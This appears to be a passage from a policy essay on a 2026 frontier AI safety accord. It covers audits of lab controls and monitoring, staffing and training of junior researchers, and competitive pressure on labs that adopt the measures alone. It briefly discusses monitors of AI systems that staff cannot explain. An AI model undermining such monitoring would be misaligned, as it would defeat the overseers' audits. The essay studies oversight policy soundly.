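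Neither the four layers nor the December commitments mention staffing levels, junior posts or training. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes passages in which the auditor assesses whether controls and monitoring are "operating as intended." A company could satisfy that auditor with a monitor that works well but that none of its staff can explain.

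The accord could still affect staffing indirectly. Each company has to staff its new team, and the auditors will want people who know how labs work. If both recruit experienced researchers, even fewer will have time to teach. But the internal team would also suit juniors on rotation, and an outside auditor with deep access could add comprehension audits later. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have separately promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, though neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

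### If only one lab pays

The main objection to all these measures is that a lab which adopts them alone may fall behind. It would pay for juniors that rivals could hire away, and would hold back releases while its competitors went ahead with theirs. If it lost its lead to a less careful lab, its precautions might even leave the world less safe. A lab that feared falling behind could keep its audits but slowly make them easier to pass.

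One reply is that most of the measures are cheap. A pilot audit program and fifty junior posts would add little to a frontier lab's spending. Delay is a bigger drawback, but it mainly affects labs whose teams fail, and those labs have the most to gain from finding out. A fault in a trained model can force a lab to retrain it. OpenAI slowed its model development after the Hugging Face incident, and preventing one such interruption could save enough to pay for years of audits. However, managers immediately see the delay caused by a pause, while the accident the pause might prevent is only a possibility.

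Another reply is that all the labs should adopt the same rules. According to Mascellino, the companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Bodkin and colleagues consider an outside mandate the strongest protection against competitive pressure. But the accord currently creates no legal requirements, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. A US law would also not cover many foreign competitors.

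The objection is much stronger against training than against audits. A lab that audits its own work keeps most of the benefit, so it has a reason to start without waiting for other labs. But the researchers it trains can leave, and US antitrust law forbids labs from agreeing not to recruit from one another. In 2010 the Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other companies give up such agreements.

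Labs could pay into a common training fund, or a government could require them to. Britain has charged large employers an apprenticeship levy since 2017. The number of new apprentices fell by about a quarter in the first full year, and many employers spent the money on courses for existing staff. A similar fund for AI research would have to pay specifically for new juniors and the hours seniors spend teaching them.
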